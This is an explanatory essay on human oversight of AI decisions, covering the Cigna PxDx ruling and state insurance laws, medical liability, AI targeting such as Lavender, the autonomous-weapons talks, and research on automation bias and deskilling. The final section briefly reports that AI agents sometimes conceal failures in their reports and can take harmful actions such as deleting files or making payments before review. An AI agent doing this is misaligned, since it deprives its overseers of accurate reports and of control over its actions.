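Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that answer on 31 March 2025 in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plans fell under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and courts often defer to an administrator's reading of such a plan. Drozd assumed that the most deferential standard applied and still ruled against Cigna on this point. He held that the plan's wording clearly does not allow an algorithm to make the decision just because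 a doctor "pushes the button".

He reached the same conclusion under a California statute that allows only a competent, licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

The ruling came at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Drozd did not find that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, and he did not say how long would be enough. Much of the case also fell away:

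- All six patients lost their claim for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the treatment.
- Three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lost their other claims too. Cigna provided evidence that their claims had never gone through PxDx, and they had none to the contrary.
- A fourth, Randall Rentsch, had waited too long to sue under state law.

Three patients could continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to run the plan in its members' interests. Two of them could also continue under California's unfair competition law. They could therefore challenge how Cigna had decided without first proving that it owed them money. *Morgan* similarly protected the Kansas City market agencies, although their right came from a statute requiring a hearing. The Cigna patients can seek an injunction requiring the insurer to change its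 process.

Drozd also explained why ERISA, which overrides many state laws on employee plans, did not override California's. ERISA exempts laws that regulate insurance, and he found that California's law qualifies because it changes what people can buy. Californians can no longer get a lower premium by accepting decisions that no clinician has reviewed. He added that a clinician's review makes the insurer more likely to pay, which is consistent with Cigna's own estimates for the nerve test.

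The patients chose not to amend their complaint. In its answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna treats the doctor's sign-off as part of the process, so the admission does not settle who decided.

By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the patients' lawyers had begun questioning its staff under oath, in coordination with a similar case in Connecticut. The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a wider class. The trial date was 30 November 2027, so a finding on what the medical directors looked at may be a year or more away.

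### What state laws require of the reviewing doctor

Several states have passed laws on AI in these decisions. They generally agree that software should not refuse care by itself, but they describe the doctor's role quite differently. To compare them, suppose a medical director spends 30 seconds on each claim. That is 25 times ProPublica's figure, but only long enough to read about 125 words at an ordinary speed.

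The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) comes closest to requiring thought about each patient. A competent clinician must make the decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Thirty seconds would rarely be enough to do this. The software must also base its output on this kind of information, which a program that compares two codes could hardly do. The law covers reviews after treatment as well. It also applies to any "other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that its program is not an "algorithm". An insurer that writes to the treating doctor to refuse a claim must give the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible.

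Texas restricts the software instead. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems* bars an insurer's reviewers from using an automated decision system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", though they may use AI for administrative support and fraud detection. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would also have barred them from using such a system to suggest, recommend or assist in a refusal. The final version dropped those words, so a doctor can perhaps read an AI's recommendation and still decide independently. But a doctor who adopts the recommendation without deciding independently has arguably let the system make part of the decision.

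The Texas provision sets no standard for the doctor's own review, though other rules may prohibit a careless one. A doctor who studies a file for an hour and is partly persuaded by an AI's recommendation could be at more risk of breaching the provision than one who refuses the claim in 30 seconds without AI.

In Utah, from January 2027, the person who refuses a request on medical grounds must exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) do not mention AI in that clause, but the National Law Review reads "any other source" as including it. The wording would also cover a nurse's recommendation. A reviewer who consults a specialist in the patient's condition is exempt from the requirement of independent judgement. A doctor could form an independent view of a simple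 request in 30 seconds, although this would be hard to prove afterwards. Utah's rule applies only to approval before treatment, so it would not cover a process like PxDx.

Arizona uses almost the same words for denied claims and adds that the medical director must review each denial individually, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). This seems to rule out signing 50 denials at once.

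Georgia's law is more permissive. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that the law, SB 544, lets AI take part in decisions on prior authorisation but requires a licensed provider's "review and approval" before a refusal. A provider could probably meet that requirement by looking at the case for 30 seconds and signing. Drozd's reasoning might still help a patient there, because he did not accept that a doctor's click turns a program's decision into the doctor's own.

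Indiana's HB 1271 bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for *downcoding* (paying for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed) without a health professional's review of the patient's medical record. This is easier to check than a requirement of independent judgement because the rule specifies which document the reviewer must look at. A thirty-second review would satisfy it only if the record was very short. Indiana also bars providers from using AI to submit claims that neither they nor a billing professional has reviewed.

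| State law | Decisions covered | What the clinician must do | Could 30 seconds be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Medical necessity, before or after treatment | Review and consider the recommendation, history and circumstances | Rarely |
| Texas SB 815 | Refusals on medical grounds | No standard in this provision, but software may not make any part of the refusal | The time spent is not the test |
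| Utah SB 319 | Refusals before treatment | Exercise independent medical judgement | In simple cases |
| Georgia SB 544 | Refusals in prior authorisation | Review and approve | Probably |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Downcoding of claims | Review the medical record | Only for a very short record |

Other states forbid insurers to rely *solely* on AI. This rule is weak on its own, because an insurer could argue that a quick sign-off was a second basis for the refusal. Washington (Silverboard and colleagues) and Iowa (PYMNTS, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*) also require qualified people to make the decision.

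State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Those workers may depend mainly on the plan's terms, so Drozd's ruling on plan wording could protect them where the new statutes do not.

### The treating doctor's standard of care

A treating doctor decides what care to give, not who pays for it. Apart from small experiments such as Utah's prescribing pilots, a licensed clinician still makes that decision. Texas has a separate law, SB 1188, that lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they act within their licence, tell their patients, and review all the records the AI creates. The American Medical Association's summary of the law mentions no duty to reach their own diagnosis before reading what the AI has written.

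In negligence cases, courts usually set the standard of care by relying on other doctors' evidence about what a competent colleague would have done. In England, under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. An AI system is not a body of medical opinion, so its recommendation is no defence by itself, and a doctor's disagreement with it does not prove negligence.

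### Liability for following advice and for rejecting it

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness caused by a blood clot in her lung. Doctors would usually scan someone with her symptoms for a clot, but her doctor sends her home without a scan. The doctor may be liable for following an AI system's advice not to scan her, or for overriding its advice to scan her in the belief that she was only anxious.

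Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the possible combinations in a 2019 article in the medical journal JAMA. They concluded that doctors mainly risk liability when they depart from usual care and the patient is harmed, whatever the AI advised. The breathless woman's doctor departed from usual care in both versions. A doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation and gives the standard treatment is fairly safe legally, even if the AI was right and the patient would have done better. They warned that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, which wastes much of its value.

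A doctor who rejects an AI's answer can rely less on usual care as a legal defence once that care includes AI. If competent colleagues routinely run scans through a system and investigate what it flags, a doctor who dismisses its warning without good reason departs from normal practice. The warning also stays on file, where the patient's lawyer can find it, and studies with mock jurors suggest that it can count against a radiologist who missed the same abnormality.

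Doctors have long faced a version of this problem with specialists' opinions. But a doctor can call a specialist to ask about a patient, and if the advice was negligent, the patient can sue the specialist as well as the doctor. An AI system may answer questions too, but nobody can sue it. The patient could bring a claim against its developer, but the doctor would still have to defend their own decision.

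Medical directors at insurers face much less of this pressure. ERISA overrides state-law claims for the loss of benefits under an employer's plan, so a patient who wins usually gets little more than the benefit. After Van Terheyden's successful appeal, Cigna had to pay the $350 it should have paid at the start. A treating doctor who carelessly missed the same deficiency could face a far larger claim if the patient then broke a hip. The new state laws spell out a duty to think for the medical director, who has less reason than the treating doctor to worry about a mistake.

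### What medical regulators expect

Medical regulators can require more thought than negligence law does, because they can act without an injury. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, issued guidance on AI in April 2024. Under that guidance, doctors are responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendations and should be able to justify following one. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Australia's regulator, Ahpra, tells practitioners to apply human judgement to any AI output, and Britain's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

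The American Medical Association, which represents doctors but does not regulate them, puts more emphasis on other parties' responsibility. Its policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. That would often be the developer or the hospital, since an emergency doctor can rarely test a system before relying on it. Holding them liable is reasonable for hidden software faults, but less reasonable when the doctor could have discovered that a recommendation was wrong by examining the patient.

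To meet the American guidance, the breathless woman's doctor would need a reason that refers to her. The doctor could write, if it were true, that she has had no recent surgery, her oxygen level is normal and her blood test makes a clot unlikely. Writing only that the system advised against a scan would not be enough. The doctor can write the reason down in a minute, but has to examine her first, and needs enough diagnostic skill to notice when the system is wrong. Some studies suggest that relying on AI can erode that skill.

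If hospitals ask for a written reason only when a doctor overrides the AI, doctors have an incentive to agree with it, as Sterz and colleagues warned. Asking for a reason whether doctors agree with the AI or override it would remove that incentive, but they would have to write many more notes, mostly about cases in which they agree.

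## What judgement must a commander exercise when AI proposes targets?

A commander usually does not see the person or building that an AI system proposes as a target, whereas an emergency doctor can examine the patient before deciding whether to trust an AI's advice. The commander has to judge from evidence that other people and machines have gathered, and if that judgement is wrong, people may die before anyone can appeal.

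### The judgements that the law requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel, Turkey and the United States have not joined it, but its core rules also bind them as customary law. Under Articles 51 and 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must make three judgements:

- *Distinction*: the target is military. Attackers must "do everything feasible to verify" this, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt.
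- *Proportionality*: the expected harm to civilians is not "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- *Precautions*: they have taken every feasible step to avoid or minimise civilian harm, for instance through the choice of weapon. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

A commander must judge proportionality rather than calculate it, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose a commander is considering a strike on a warehouse where the enemy stores rocket parts. Software might estimate that the strike would kill nine civilians at noon but two at 3 a.m. The estimate helps the commander choose a time, but it does not settle whether two deaths would be excessive. That depends partly on the military advantage, which is large if the enemy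 is about to attack and small if it has lost its launchers. A programmer could build in a fixed ratio of deaths to rockets, but choosing the ratio would itself be a judgement, made before anyone knew the facts of the attack.

People also weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give them the same relative values. It suggested using the values of a "reasonable military commander".

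The tribunal stated the test more precisely in *Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo. It considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander's honest belief that casualties would not be excessive is not enough, just as an honest belief is not enough for American lawyers under Rule 11. But the test depends on what the commander could have known at the time, so a reasonable decision does not become unlawful because it turns out badly.

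### What a commander must know about the recommendation

Protocol I does not mention AI, but "reasonable use" of an AI recommendation must involve some idea of how reliable the system is where the commander is using it. Suppose a system flags 90% of the warehouses that hold weapons and wrongly flags 5% of those that do not. In a district where half of 1,000 warehouses hold weapons, it flags 450 correctly and 25 wrongly, so about 95% of its proposals are right. In a district where only 20 of 1,000 hold weapons, it flags 18 correctly and 49 wrongly, so only about 27% are right. The system's error rates are the same in both districts, but a commander who knew only its results from the first would greatly overestimate how likely a proposal in the second is to be right.

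The commander also needs to know what evidence the proposal depends on. A drone image from this morning showing men unloading rockets is much better evidence than a week-old phone signal. If the system gives only a score, the commander cannot tell which kind of evidence produced it, or notice when a source contradicts something the staff already know.

The time available limits how much a commander can check. A warehouse will still be there in an hour, so the commander can send a drone to look again. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile has only seconds, so most of the thinking has to happen earlier, when someone decides where the defensive system may operate and what it may shoot at.

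A commander can exercise this judgement without understanding the model's internal workings. Commanders have always relied on intelligence staff to sift evidence. If a system has proved more accurate than tired analysts, ignoring it might be a failure to take a feasible precaution. But a commander who never asks about the system's error rate, when the staff know it, is not making reasonable use of the available information.

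### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system used in the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, the army largely treated Lavender's output as an order and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

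The Israeli military denied this. It said that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. Its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and it assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike. The officers' accounts are anonymous and hard for outsiders to check, but the military's directives, like Uber's protocols for reviewing drivers, show only what staff were supposed to do.

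If the reports are right, these approvals breached the duty to verify. Being a man is not evidence of being a fighter, so the check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The army could hardly argue that further checks were not feasible, since according to the same reports it often waited until the men were at home with their families. This suggests that many posed no immediate threat. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army needs thoroughly verified information before it targets a civilian for taking part in hostilities.

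The best defence would be that other staff had verified the targets before or after the 20 seconds. The law sets no minimum time for any one officer, but it requires the attacking force as a whole to do what is feasible. Without such checks, an attacker breaches this duty even if the target turns out to be a fighter.

The officers also said that the army had at times allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Such a limit can be a useful safeguard if officers need a general's approval to exceed it. But if officers treated it as permission for every strike below the limit, nobody weighed the civilian deaths expected from each strike against the advantage of killing that particular man.

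Israel would be responsible as a state for such breaches and would owe reparation, even if no one proved that an officer intended to kill civilians.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

For more than a decade, governments have debated how to describe the human role, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind. Since 2012, US Directive 3000.09 has required designs that let the people in charge of such weapons apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the level varies with the mission and the system. For example, a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, may need more human input in the moment when used over a city than a system defending against drones does.

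This formula protects cognitive agency more than cognitive engagement, because it requires weapons to be designed to leave room for judgement. The directive separately requires people who use these weapons to take appropriate care and comply with the law of war. It does not specify how much time or evidence is appropriate, so a military under pressure can decide that very little is enough. The Lieber Institute article makes this point with the Lavender reports, and recommends minimum review procedures and stricter control of high-risk functions. The United States replies that no single threshold suits every weapon, and that the law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in international talks and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

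### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, calls for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Its delegate told United Nations talks that humans must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but do not have to control the weapon directly, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

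This requires more of a commander than being present and able to press a stop button. Someone who launches a weapon that will search an area for six hours has to foresee who might enter the area during that time. Limiting what the weapon may attack would make this easier. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military target, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

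The ICRC does not propose a maximum area or duration, so commanders would still have to judge how far ahead they can foresee a weapon's effects.

### What states had agreed by December 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, a human would assess the legal obligations, particularly as they relate to the effects of the system's choice of targets, and states would take measures against automation bias.

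In the final session, the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". The new order matters because "human" now clearly describes only the judgement. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged states to apply the word to both control and judgement. Israel preferred the new phrase because the old one could suggest continuous human control over a system while it operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through a system's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it.

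The United Nations transcript shows that governments understood the requirement differently. In the United Kingdom's view, a human judges the expected harm and the anticipated advantage, as Article 57 requires, and control measures then put that judgement into effect. Bangladesh wanted more than a general legal assessment, so that human involvement would not become "merely remote or procedural". Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to put their judgement into effect throughout a system's operation, arguing that an air defence crew may have only seconds to react.

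The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and describes how people exercise them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the reference to control and human judgement creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. On Turkey's reading, the report requires no more judgement from a commander than existing law does.

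The report may not apply to a system like Lavender. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". If an officer approves each target and a pilot drops the bomb, the software that proposed the target seems to fall outside this description. But EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the wording could cover loose networks of sensors, software and weapons, and that it depends on what a system is capable of doing. A network that normally waits for an officer's approval, but could fire without it, might therefore count as an autonomous weapon. Either way, the ordinary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions clearly apply to an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a proposed target.

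The report does not bind states. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's review conference failed on 21 November to agree to negotiate a treaty because powers including the United States and Russia opposed doing so. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

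### When a wrong strike is a crime

An attack can be unlawful without being a war crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, it is a crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. In wars between states, it is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

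An officer who trusts a mistaken AI recommendation usually has neither state of mind, because the officer believes the target is a fighter. Perversely, an officer who reads the file, notices that the man is probably a teacher and approves the strike anyway may have committed a war crime, while one who never opens the file knows too little to be guilty. A court could infer knowledge if the second officer had deliberately avoided the file, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove.

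The same gap exists without AI. In October 2015 the crew of a US aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. US military investigators found breaches of the law of war but no war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, and none faced criminal charges.

A known error rate complicates the officer's defence. If one in ten proposals is wrong and the errors are independent, an officer who approves 50 of them has a 99.5% chance of approving at least one wrong target. The officer can foresee the mistake without knowing which approval it will be. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted in *Galić* that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and recklessness would describe this officer's state of mind fairly well. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter,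 requiring a person to mean to cause a result or to know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor might argue that a general who approved thousands of such strikes had that knowledge, but foreseeing mistakes is different from intending to attack civilians.

*Command responsibility* makes military superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it applies to commanders who had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes, knew or in the circumstances should have known about them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to stop them or refer them for investigation. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. A general who receives repeated reports that officers are knowingly approving strikes on civilians and blaming the software cannot escape liability by not reading them.

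But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and an AI system cannot commit one. If every officer honestly believed the system's proposals, no subordinate committed a crime for which the general could be held responsible, even if the general knew that nobody was checking the proposals. A prosecutor would then have to show that the general personally had the intent or knowledge the crime requires, for example by proving that the general ordered the strikes knowing the civilian deaths would be clearly excessive.

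## Do people who review AI output think about it?

The Israeli officers who described approving a target in about 20 seconds were working under wartime pressure, but in experiments people also accept wrong AI output when they have plenty of time. How often they do so depends heavily on the task and their expertise. Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and ignore advice that would have helped them.

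### What automation research had already found

Psychologists have studied people who monitor machines since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock-like dial for an occasional double jump of its hand. Within half an hour, the volunteers were missing noticeably more of the jumps.

People also miss a larger share of things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so its reviewers probably miss a larger share of them.

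Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people who monitored a consistently reliable automated system alongside other tasks often missed its failures. People whose only task was monitoring were much better at catching them.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 essay about industrial plants. Engineers automate the routine work and leave an operator to step in when something goes wrong. But operators who no longer do the routine work lose their skill, and the cases that need a person are usually the hardest. A benefits officer who has only approved drafts for three years may no longer be able to judge a spinal condition from the medical reports.

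### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors.

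The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. The doctors had 75 minutes for six patients, or 12.5 minutes each, which is slightly more than the benefits officer has for each claim.

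The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the other group got from good advice. The doctors given wrong advice might have done no better alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did measure how they performed without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct AI advice greatly increased their chance of a right decision, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check.

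Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with 20 radiology residents, also found that more training strongly protected against wrong suggestions, although the sample was small and the residents judged written descriptions instead of images.

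In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the evidence of harm from relying on AI as signals that researchers still need to confirm, because it comes from single studies or studies with design limitations. The size of the effect does seem unconfirmed, but its existence is harder to doubt because the effect appears across different kinds of medical task.

### Puzzle solvers with a chatbot

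Shaw and Nave based their account of cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* on three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that feels right, and could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and that wrong answer to others.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

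The 80% figure probably overstates how much thinking people gave up, because many of them would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer alone. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles overall, but when they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% compared with 75%).

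In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants who received neither money nor feedback. But they solved only 46% of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong, compared with 64% of the puzzles they attempted without it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money and the feedback, which showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong. A benefits officer rarely gets such feedback, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

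People with AI advice are also less willing to admit ignorance, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). This held even when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy. An officer who has adopted the AI's answer sees no reason to ask for another medical report, even if the file does not settle the claim. The AI in this experiment was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right.

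### Recruiters, officials and judges

In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of oversight that the AI Act relies on. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from a system designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

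Interviews afterwards showed that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the AI. But even a recruiter who cares about fairness and has extra time for each application would struggle to detect discrimination by reviewing applications one at a time. Each rejection may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern becomes visible only across many applicants.

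Research on public officials is less discouraging. In a 2023 study of 1,345 Dutch civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that the officials were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. A national scandal shortly before the experiment, over an algorithm that the authorities had used to police childcare benefits, may have affected the result. The comparison also does not show whether the officials relied too much on both kinds of advice.

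American judges have often resisted algorithms. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found that this changed their decisions only slightly and that they drifted back towards their earlier habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the court would see a risk score and recommendation. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2024 that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail. Following the algorithm automatically would generally have produced worse decisions, so the court was right not to defer to it.

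Judges differ from the benefits officer in ways that probably matter. They have decided such cases for years without a score, and they hear from both sides. They also receive a score to consider, whereas the officer receives a finished decision and only has to sign it.

### Review that works, and advice that goes unused

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either in the standard way, by two radiologists, or with AI support. The AI sorted the images by risk, so one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

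Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44% less reading. No more cancers came to light between screenings in the AI group than in the standard-reading group (1.55 compared with 1.76 per 1,000 women), so the radiologists were not missing other cancers instead. False alarms did not increase.

The trial tested the arrangement as a whole and did not measure how hard any radiologist thought about an image. Part of the benefit may have come from assigning a second radiologist to the images that most needed one, much as Samaha suggests overloaded officials should save their attention for important decisions. The radiologists could also see the original image, while an officer who reads only the AI's draft can't see the material it was based on.

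Doctors sometimes gain almost nothing from using a system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These doctors evidently had a better source of answers available and made little use of it. They may have distrusted it or not known how to question it. Dismissing an AI's view without considering it takes no more thought than accepting it blindly, so a reviewer who often disagrees with the AI is not necessarily careful.

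### Whether people lose the skill to check

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not others, and the researchers compared examinations done without it before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

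The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the centres also performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

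Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with the AI switched on, which is also puzzling because it is below the original 28.4%. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it.

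*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant, although three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

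The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may therefore be temporary. If so, the doctors had got used to AI help and were paying less attention without it, but could still do the work. That would be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Neither study shows what happens after ten years of use.

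The risk may be greater for people who never acquire the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge. Calculators and spreadsheets did not have this effect, which the study attributes to students still doing the reasoning themselves. A recruit who has only ever signed AI drafts has no earlier practice to go back to, unlike an officer who learned to assess disability claims before AI arrived and has since got out of practice.

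### Supervising an AI agent

An *AI agent* carries out a chain of steps with little human direction. One that handled disability claims might request hospital records, decide which reports to read, write to employers and then draft the decision. The officer who reviews the draft would need to check those steps too. A medical report may be missing because of a choice the agent made an hour earlier and did not mention.

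In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on other people's research to explain why reviewing an AI agent's work is harder than reviewing a single answer. Agents produce plans, messages and records of their actions faster than anyone can read them, and some of their reports conceal failures. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as "approval fatigue". Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

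A review at the end may also come too late. An agent can delete a file, send private data to the wrong person or make a payment before the user sees the final output. Users therefore have to supervise the agent carefully while it works, but people usually use agents to avoid having to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may train later systems on users' approvals, in which case careless approvals would teach those systems that poor work is acceptable.

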